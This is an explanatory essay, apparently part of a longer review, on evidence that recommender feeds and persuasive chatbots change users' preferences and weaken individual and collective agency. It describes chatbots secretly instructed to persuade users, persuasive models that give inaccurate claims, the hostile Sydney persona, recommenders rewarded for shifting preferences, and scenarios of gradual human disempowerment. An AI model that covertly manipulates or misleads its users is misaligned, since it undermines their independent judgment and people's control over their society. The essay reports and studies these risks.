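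Her January preferences are the simplest baseline, but people change anyway, and a system that penalized every change would try to keep her as she was. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used a random feed to approximate having no recommender. But nobody lives with a random feed, and it would also influence people. Even without any feed, people get their tastes from parents, friends, television and the local library. Since no preferences are free of outside influence, choosing a baseline means choosing which influences to accept.

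The choice of baseline also affects remedies. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes training a system as if its actions had no effect on a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's opinions, and that part took its natural course. This removes the incentive to change the user's opinions, but the system can still change them as a side effect, and someone has to decide what "natural" means.

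Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compared eight goals that a designer might give a system whose users can change. None was satisfactory.

| Goal | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfy people at each moment, by the wants they have then | Rewards converting Bob |
| Satisfy the wants they have at the end | Ignores their earlier objections |
| Satisfy the wants they start with | Can lock them into old wants |
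| Satisfy the wants they would have had without the system | Cannot help them improve on that course |
| Satisfy people at each moment without influencing them | Often allows only inaction |
| Satisfy people in the next moment only | Still rewards clickbait |
| Satisfy one set of wants chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Do no worse than inaction by any set of wants they could have | Often allows only inaction |

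A system designed to serve a person's original wants may still interfere with that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he lived it. An assistant designed to serve his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry even though it made him miserable.

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting shifts in preferences instead of banning them. At each step, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a chosen baseline. They cap both the distance at each step and the total over time. A shift of 20 percentage points that lasts 90 sessions would add 90 × 0.2 = 18 to the total, while the same shift for five sessions would add one. The baseline can vary with the setting, so a teaching program might be compared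 with a human tutor. They admit that no intervention doesn't work as a baseline when a person's existing course involves addiction or violence, because leaving her on it may reduce her agency more than changing it would.

Platforms could also ask people what they want. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues suggested asking, for example, how much time someone would like to spend on Facebook next month, and whether she approves of a change once it has happened. Her earlier answer shows what she wanted before the influence, though some later changes may be improvements she could not have foreseen. Neither answer alone is enough to judge whether a change is acceptable, but one she rejected in advance and regrets afterwards is hard to defend under any baseline.

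### What real systems optimize

The main objection to these models is that many deployed recommenders do not plan ahead. They select each item based only on the expected response to it, so they would never show content that gets fewer clicks for ten sessions in order to shift a user's preferences and get more clicks later. This is a good reason to doubt that the feeds of the 2010s used long-term strategies to change their users. The objection is weaker when a company keeps whichever version of its recommender raises use over several months. It also does not rule out recommenders changing preferences as a side effect, or because the change raises clicks immediately.

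Companies have also shown interest in longer horizons. Kasirzadeh and Evans cited publications describing reinforcement learning at Facebook, and *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies it to the lasting relationship between users and the people whose posts they follow. Such a system could earn more reward by changing its users, but it may not learn how. Its data may be too noisy to link a video shown tonight to a click three months later, and finding people better videos may be an easier way to get that click.

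Most of the simulated users were also passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who adjust how much they engage with recommended content to limit the drift in their opinions. Under some conditions, the recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly, and these users are better off despite consuming less. But to respond this way, users must notice the drift and care about it, which a thorough shift in their preferences might prevent.

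Outsiders have little direct knowledge of what companies optimize. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues reported that almost all popular platforms kept their recommenders secret. X, formerly Twitter, has since published new ranking code, on 20 January 2026 according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes an expanded release on 15 May. According to an unofficial guide by dicemanorama (2026), the model predicts the probability of 19 kinds of reaction to a post, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a block has a weight of −20. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block would then score 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and move down the feed.

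That formula scores each post by the reactions to that post, as a one-step system would. It does not show how X chooses the weights or decides which version of the model to keep, and those decisions could reward preference shifts over longer periods. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann judged the release less transparent than it might seem. He noted that earlier code had openly shown a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. Researchers therefore have to study users to find out whether the feed changes what people want, since reading the code is a poor way to do so.

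## How far feeds and persuasive chatbots have been shown to change people

Premise 2 implies that people whose feed changes, or who talk to a chatbot with a different aim, will come to believe or want different things. Researchers have tested this by changing the system for a random part of a group and later comparing them with the rest. They have run these trials on Facebook, Instagram and X, and with chatbots told to argue for a political position. Most of the trials measured political opinions, which are easy to survey and matter in elections but are only a small part of what a feed might change.

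### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics ran a set of large experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched a sample of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The usual algorithm had apparently kept some unreliable material away from them. Despite these changes, the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization.

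This result counts against premise 2, since replacing a feed that shapes people's opinions should change those opinions. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that the project's first four papers showed the limits of trying to reduce polarization by altering feeds. But switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. The participants had also used the algorithm before the experiment began, so it might already have changed them.

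### Moving hostile posts up or down

A narrower change might have a clearer effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved only the hostile political posts in users' feeds. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

Researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and gave them a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as animosity toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated posts with at least four as hostile. The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline. For the remaining week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others', while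 control groups kept their feeds unchanged.

Participants then rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts during the week felt about 2 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compared these shifts with roughly three years of change in Americans' hostility across party lines. Beckwith writes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

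The estimate is also rough. The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect. People shown fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100, but the difference was gone by the final survey. About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. A feed can therefore change people slightly without their noticing, which the fading scenario requires, though a two-degree change would be hard for anyone to notice.

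The preprint reports no significant change in how much people used X, liked posts or shared them. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than milder ones. If that is true in general, a feed that ranks posts by engagement promotes hostility mainly because it promotes politics, and a company could rank hostile posts lower without people using its platform much less.

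### Switching X's algorithm on and off

To test whether an algorithm changes people when they first start using it, researchers need users who aren't already using one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found such users on X, which let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the study and the rest had used the algorithmic one.

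The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on their old feed.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
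| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Across all questions on policy and current news, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, about as far as from the 50th to the 55th percentile. It had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows.

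Gauthier and colleagues also compared the first 100 posts users would see on each feed. Posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Posts from news organizations were 58% less common there, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts only 3% more common. Even for Democrats, conservative posts made up a larger share of the political posts they saw. The algorithmic feed therefore did more than reflect its users' opinions, contrary to what premise 1 would suggest, although the people whose views changed seem to have been mainly Republicans and independents.

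The gap between the two columns matters for whether such changes can be undone. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists, and they would still see those accounts in the chronological feed if they switched it off. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Facebook's algorithm may have changed whom people followed in a similar way before 2020, in which case the earlier experiment could not show how it had affected people when they first used it.

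If a government banned algorithmic feeds, opinions might therefore stay roughly where the feeds had left them. This is still far from irreversible. Anyone can unfollow an account in a few seconds, opinions may need longer than seven weeks to drift back, and quitting a platform altogether has had political effects in some experiments. Differences between users may also explain part of the gap. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more often had a college education. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the gap, but these users may also have cared more about controlling what they saw, which the researchers couldn't measure.

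The figures also suggest that the shift levels off. After seven weeks, 25% of the people who had switched the algorithm on thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 23% of long-standing users who kept it on. In both groups, 41% had a negative view of Zelensky. If the algorithm kept moving people at the same rate for years, the long-standing users would probably have shifted much further. This comparison is not randomized, but the effect looks more like a single step than the continuing drift that the fading scenario requires.

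The same trial is a rough check on whether ranking by engagement gives users what they want. Switching the algorithm on made people use X more but had no detectable effect on their well-being. That could mean the feed keeps people on X without doing them much good, or that it is pleasant, minor entertainment. To distinguish between these, researchers would have to ask users which posts they were glad to have seen and compare their answers with the ranking.

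### Chatbots told to persuade

Unlike an ordinary post, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had tens of thousands of UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

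On average across conditions, the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Talking to GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 US election, chatbots raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). About a third of this effect remained a month later. The 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Science in Poland reports effects about three times as large in Canada and Poland. In Canada, the effect fell by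 more than half when the chatbot could not refer to facts and data.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points to the shift in people's views, although many people fear that chatbots will learn and exploit a person's weak points. Instructions to supply facts and evidence had a larger effect, producing a shift of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with roughly another 0.3 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed in the training they received after their initial training on text were 3.5 points apart, whereas a tenfold increase in computing power predicted a gain of only 1.6.

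The small effect of tailoring weakens the idea that detailed information about someone gives a system special power over them. It doesn't rule that idea out, because these models were given only participants' initial opinions, their reasons and some demographic facts, while a companion chatbot may have a record of years of conversation.

More persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, make 22 checkable claims per conversation and get about 30% of them wrong. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded anyone, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026),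 David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the American studies, pointed out that accurate claims can also mislead by omission. In the model of delusional spirals, the chatbot that told only the truth misled its user in this way.

Later experiments compared chatbots with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage seems to have come from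 how much information it could supply rather than from unusual insight into people.

This makes the effect on agency harder to judge. Someone who changes her mind because she learned relevant facts is using her judgment, and by Sharma and colleagues' definition she has lost no agency. But if a third of the facts are false, or if the chatbot left out all the opposing evidence, she may have a distorted picture while believing that she weighed the evidence.

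Changing people's opinions is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A supporter who signs is acting on her own values, so the chatbot may have increased her agency, unless she would rather have spent her effort on something else.

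### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these chatbot experiments, researchers had people discuss a chosen political topic. A company that secretly wanted to sway its users would first have to get them talking about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building their own chatbot service and giving it to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

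The 3,160 participants used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

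Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, roughly from the 50th to the 51st percentile, which was barely distinguishable from no effect. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly from the 50th to the 64th percentile. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and 21 with the open conversation.

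One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to persuade people. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. This happened even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and, when exposure proved low, added economic news and suggested topics to the service.

But a lack of openings can't explain the whole difference. Among people for whom the secret instructions led to at least one persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many such conversations as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion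 was open.

The models themselves could persuade people, since both considerably changed views on basic income in a separate test with open conversations. One of them belonged to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Velez and colleagues, 2026) found that models in this family tended to be more persuasive than competitors' models. In another test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same service and told the chatbot to present it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

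Participants also seem to have sensed the hidden persuasion. They were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the trial. The title *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates that suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive. A company that made its chatbot argue harder would therefore risk losing users and influence.

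A determined company might still persuade people more effectively, because the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the models to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. But the researchers had picked an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily. They noted that in late September 2026 only about 1 in 10,000 US conversations with Claude asked for a voting recommendation, so users who consult a chatbot about candidates, like the payroll clerk in the imagined day, are still rare.

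The experiment is good evidence against a version of premise 2 in which a company quietly leads its users to opinions it has chosen. But the fading scenario doesn't need such a company, and the weak effect of hidden opposition is little evidence about the effect of open agreement. The hidden chatbot contradicted people on a subject they had seldom raised, while a sycophantic chatbot agrees with them on a subject they brought up themselves. A man who asks every evening whether his wife is being unfair gives the chatbot frequent chances to influence him, and he is unlikely to suspect bias when it takes his side.

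### Years of use, whole societies and agency

The longest of the trials on X and of hidden persuasion lasted eight weeks, so their effects can't safely be added up to predict a decade. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month and each moves her by 10 points. A month after the first, 4 points remain, as in the British experiments. If 60% of the remaining shift fades each month, the effects level off, and she begins each new conversation no more than about 7 points from her original position. If the 4 points are permanent, 12 equally effective conversations will leave her 48 points away. A single follow-up after one month can't distinguish between these patterns, so researchers would need to measure the same people again after six months or a year.

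The trials also changed the system only for scattered individuals, while their families, newspapers and politicians stayed the same. A participant whose views drifted might still hear different views from the people around her, but if everyone's feed changed, those people would be drifting too. Suppose a feed directly moves each person by 2 points, and each person also moves half as far as the people around her. The total shift x then satisfies x = 2 + 0.5x, so everyone moves by 4 points, twice as far as a trial on scattered users would show. If each person moved nine-tenths as far as the people around her, the total would be 20 points. The total can also be smaller than a trial would show, since people may react against a trend, and two parties with equally persuasive chatbots may largely cancel each other out. Comparing users with and without the changed system in one society cannot show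 whether social effects increase or reduce the shift, because both groups live among the same people.

Even a long trial of a whole town wouldn't show whether people had lost agency if it measured only their opinions. One woman might read strong evidence about basic income and change her mind. Another might keep the same opinion for ten years because nothing in her feed led her to examine it. A survey would record a large effect on the first woman and none on the second, although it is the second whose independence of judgment is in doubt. So neither the Facebook result nor the large effects of persuasive chatbots show whether people kept their agency.

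Premise 3 concerns whether people still start things without being asked. The petition experiments come closer to testing this because they recorded what people did, but the chatbot chose the cause and asked for the signature. Researchers could instead change people's feeds or chatbots for a year, then tell them about an unfamiliar problem in their town, such as a plan to close the library. They could record who looked for information that the feed or chatbot had not offered, who discussed the problem with a neighbour, and who went to a meeting about it.

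## From absorbed individuals to a society that cannot steer itself

Whether a town saves its library depends on both how many residents care about it and how many others each one waits for before joining a campaign. Suppose 100 residents are willing to join. The boldest needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to the most timid, who needs 99. The boldest person starts, each new member brings in another, and all 100 join. But if the second-boldest waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made examples of this kind well known in the 1970s.

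A survey would detect almost no difference between the residents in the two cases. It is therefore hard to judge from studies of individuals whether individual losses add up to a loss of collective agency (premise 4). A small change in many people might stop a society from acting, while a large change might make no difference if it doesn't affect the few people who initiate action. A small change could also restore collective action, since persuading one hesitant person in the example would restart the campaign.

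### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail how a whole society could gradually lose control of its future. They call a system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
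3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can use its profits to lobby for weaker regulation, for example, and then make larger profits.
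6. If several systems drift together, people will eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the influence people have without trying. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%, so companies need people as customers and workers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and so can act more independently of them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might similarly become less responsive to its citizens, even if it still held elections.

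The state could tax those companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem, because citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them.

In this account, people lose influence mainly because AI replaces them, whether or not they are absorbed in anything. If one automated plant paid 95% of a town's budget and needed no local workers or customers, the residents would have little leverage over it, even if they all thought independently, attended council meetings and never opened a feed. Absorption contributes by making people less likely to resist being replaced. An AI companion also replaces people directly when it takes the place of a friend. The thesis gives a reason to expect a loss of collective agency, but it does not show that absorption would cause one.

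### Culture without human hosts

Absorption matters most in Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture, by which they mean beliefs, values, practices, art and media. They treat ideas as competing to be copied, much as genes do. Some ideas, such as recipes, craft techniques and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or forcing them to take part.

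Until now, every idea has needed living people to hold it and pass it on. Ideas that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have since almost died out. Kulveit and colleagues call this limit a guardrail and admit it is far from perfect. It did little to stop slavery, which lasted for thousands of years, because an idea can ruin many lives and still leave a community strong enough to compete.

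AI could remove the limit by taking over the work of making, spreading and selecting ideas. One program could write a sermon, another could post it, and a third could decide who sees it. Machines might then keep an ideology alive even if it harmed every person who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot came across a moody, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. They posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and companies trained later models on data that included this text. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, would slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney was easy for models to reproduce, but it became famous largely because people thought it worth sharing.

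Kulveit and colleagues compare the lessons societies slowly learned about recognising spam and online propaganda to antibodies. They also worry that AI could produce and test new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. Avoiding AI systems would become harder too, because it would mean missing a growing share of conversation and entertainment.

Critics answer that whoever makes culture still needs an audience. If people keep most of the money, companies have to sell them things they want, and few people want an ideology that will kill them. People lost in addictive entertainment would visibly do badly, and others, including their children, would copy those doing better. This is a good reason to doubt that openly destructive ideas would take over. The argument is weaker against the fading scenario, in which the absorbed person has a job, a clean house and a pleasant evening,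 so nobody looking at her life would see anything wrong.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people may live well but have less and less say compared with AI systems. In the second, they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking share of economic activity | AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials, and some people cannot afford necessities |
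| Culture | Human art and traditions flourish but have little influence on the wider culture | People cannot follow most of the culture around them, or serve as a resource in battles they barely understand |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write laws and explain them | People cannot understand the law without AI, and the state treats human decisions as a security risk |

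Kulveit and colleagues suggest comparing relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of them produce more elaborate traditional art, share knowledge more widely and form closer ties between tribes, yet their cultures are marginal within the states around them. The comparison illustrates how a culture can thrive without much power, but it is little guide to a peaceful loss of power, because these peoples lost theirs largely through conquest and dispossession. The paper compares people under absolute disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

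The fading scenario mostly involves relative disempowerment, which might not last. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, described a possible sequence to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025. For a long time, people might enjoy luxury apartments while a machine economy grew around them. Eventually land, power or some other basic resource would run short. A family's acre could then look "criminally decadent", because the same energy could run millions of digital beings that others considered more deserving.

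### Platforms that their users would rather not have

A society can also get stuck when its members know what they want. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes products that people feel pressed to use because others do, although they would prefer that the products did not exist. Suppose a student's social life is worth 10 points to her if nobody has a certain app. Once everyone else has the app, her social life is worth 4 points if she joins and 2 if she doesn't, so she joins. If every student reasons this way, they all end up with 4 points instead of 10.

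To test for such a trap, the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how they valued four weeks of TikTok or Instagram. They used real money to encourage honest answers. A student who named the amount she would need to leave a platform might later get a randomly chosen offer, but only if it was at least that amount. The average answers depended heavily on what other students would do.

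| Four weeks off the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| User leaves, and some other students probably do too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants at the university leave (users' average) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants at the university leave (average including nonusers) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

After counting the harm to people who stay away, the original paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), concluded that both platforms leave their users worse off, although the first row alone suggests a benefit. Among users who wished a platform would disappear, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. A company can therefore gain users by making life outside its platform worse. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without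 an account.

Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform, so the average depends partly on how strongly that minority felt. Among TikTok users the figure was 60%, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may have liked a month's break on campus without wanting TikTok to vanish. Bursztyn and colleagues note that college students differ from other users. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that organises shared breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

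These students seem to have kept their independent judgment, but they lacked a way to leave together. A university, a school board or a legislature could provide one. The trap becomes a lasting loss of collective agency only if those institutions cannot act either.

### When chatbots and their users learn from each other

AI companies train new models partly on conversations with earlier ones. If a chatbot influences what its users think, it also influences what the next version learns from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

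In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person takes an imperfect measurement and updates her estimate. The AI combines everybody's estimates and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on her own earlier estimate. She therefore counts that estimate twice and becomes too confident, and the AI learns from her overconfidence in the next round.

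The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives each person's estimate and λ₂ how much weight each person gives the AI's, where 0 means ignoring an estimate and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With N − 1 people and one AI, the group locks into a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and reaches the truth otherwise. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and everyone gets it right in the end. At 0.11 it is 1.21 and everyone gets it wrong. Above the threshold, the loop multiplies early errors in every round, while new measurements arrive only at a steady rate and can never catch up.

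An AI that simply averaged its users' views would give each person less weight as their number grew, so even a hundred million users would not guarantee a product above 1. If λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the condition reduces to λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The example also leaves out conversations between people, who might otherwise notice that their measurements disagree with the AI's report. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking could pull a real society away from lock-in, as could knowledge that an AI gains without human help.

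They next simulated 100 people discussing four contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. A small language model played each person and the authority they consulted, which drew its opinions from theirs. By the end, the group had gathered near one extreme on every question. However, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and copies of one language model may agree much more readily than people do.

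The real-world test used WildChat, a year-long record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Qiu and colleagues used software to extract the concepts in users' messages, then measured how varied the moral, political and religious ones were. They expected this variety to fall over time, and to fall faster after each switch to a version trained on newer human data.

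On their main measure, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend did turn downward after all three updates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. A new version may simply be better at certain tasks and attract more messages about them. The messages also show what people ask a chatbot about rather than what they believe. Someone who stops asking about religion may be discussing it with a priest instead.

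If the hypothesis is right, a shared chatbot makes people more alike, whereas a self-absorbed person keeps hearing her own opinions. Qiu and colleagues think that personalising chatbots would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Either change could weaken collective agency, because people can't choose alternatives they have stopped imagining, and may never agree that their town has a problem if they have no facts in common.

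### What population figures show

If absorption were already weakening whole societies, it might show in how people spend their time. However, a Financial Times analysis in The Irish Times' *Has social media finally peaked?* (2025) used data from 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries and concluded that social media use had peaked in 2022. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on social media* (2025), adults in developed countries spent 2 hours and 20 minutes a day on social media at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022. Teenagers and people in their twenties had cut back the most.

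However, FlowingData's *Passed peak social media maybe* (2025) points out that social media use still seemed to be rising in North America. Since 2014, the share of people who use social media to keep up with friends, express themselves or meet people has fallen by more than a quarter, while more people open it just to fill spare time. People could therefore be spending less time on feeds but be more absorbed in them. Some of the lost time may also have moved to chatbots, which these figures do not count as social media.

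Americans socialised for an average of 35 minutes a day in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The share who socialised at all on a given day fell from 38% to 30%. Time spent on games and leisure computer use, a category that includes both social media and board games, rose from 25 to 37 minutes. The survey records only a person's main activity, so it does not count phone use during dinner. It also has no data for six weeks of autumn 2025, when the government shut down.

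Feeds are only one possible cause of the decline in socialising. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, also lists remote work, larger homes, food delivery and the closure of libraries, cafés and churches. She puts average socialising time two decades ago at 45 minutes a day, so part of the decline came before 2015. Among people aged 15 to 24, it fell from an hour a day to 35 minutes.

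Americans aged 15 to 29 also spend more time alone, up from about four hours a day in 2010 to six in 2023 (Our World in Data, 2025). The increase was sharp during the pandemic and never reversed. The survey counts a person on a video call as alone if nobody else is in the room. Being alone also doesn't necessarily mean being lonely, as Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend time with over their lives?* notes about older people.

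The Resolution Foundation's *All by myself* (2026) reports that time alone in Britain has increased most among young men. Men aged 18 to 29 spend two hours more alone each day than in 2014–15, bringing the total to over two-fifths of their waking hours. But women over 60 and men over 70 spend roughly an hour to an hour and a half less alone each day than they did then, so British society as a whole is not withdrawing from company.

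Voting figures are evidence against a general retreat from public life. Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026) reports that 49% of eligible people voted in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Only the 2018 midterms have had a higher rate since 1914, according to Political Wire's *Surprising Turnout Rates in 2026 Midterms* (2026), although turnout was not high everywhere. The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, cites an estimate of 124.3 million ballots, compared with about 112 million in 2022. Choi (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that a Republican pollster thought many of the additional voters were infrequent voters angry about the economy, the war with Iran and petrol prices.

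People who rarely vote noticed that something had gone wrong and acted on it, which is part of what collective agency requires. But voting takes about an hour every two years, and the payroll clerk in the imagined day votes too. Better evidence of that agency would be how many people stand for local office, found associations or contest council decisions, especially among those who grew up with algorithmic feeds.

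### Rule by a few

If most people did withdraw, those who remained active, or who owned the AI systems, might run society. That could be terrible for everyone else, but some humans would still be in control.

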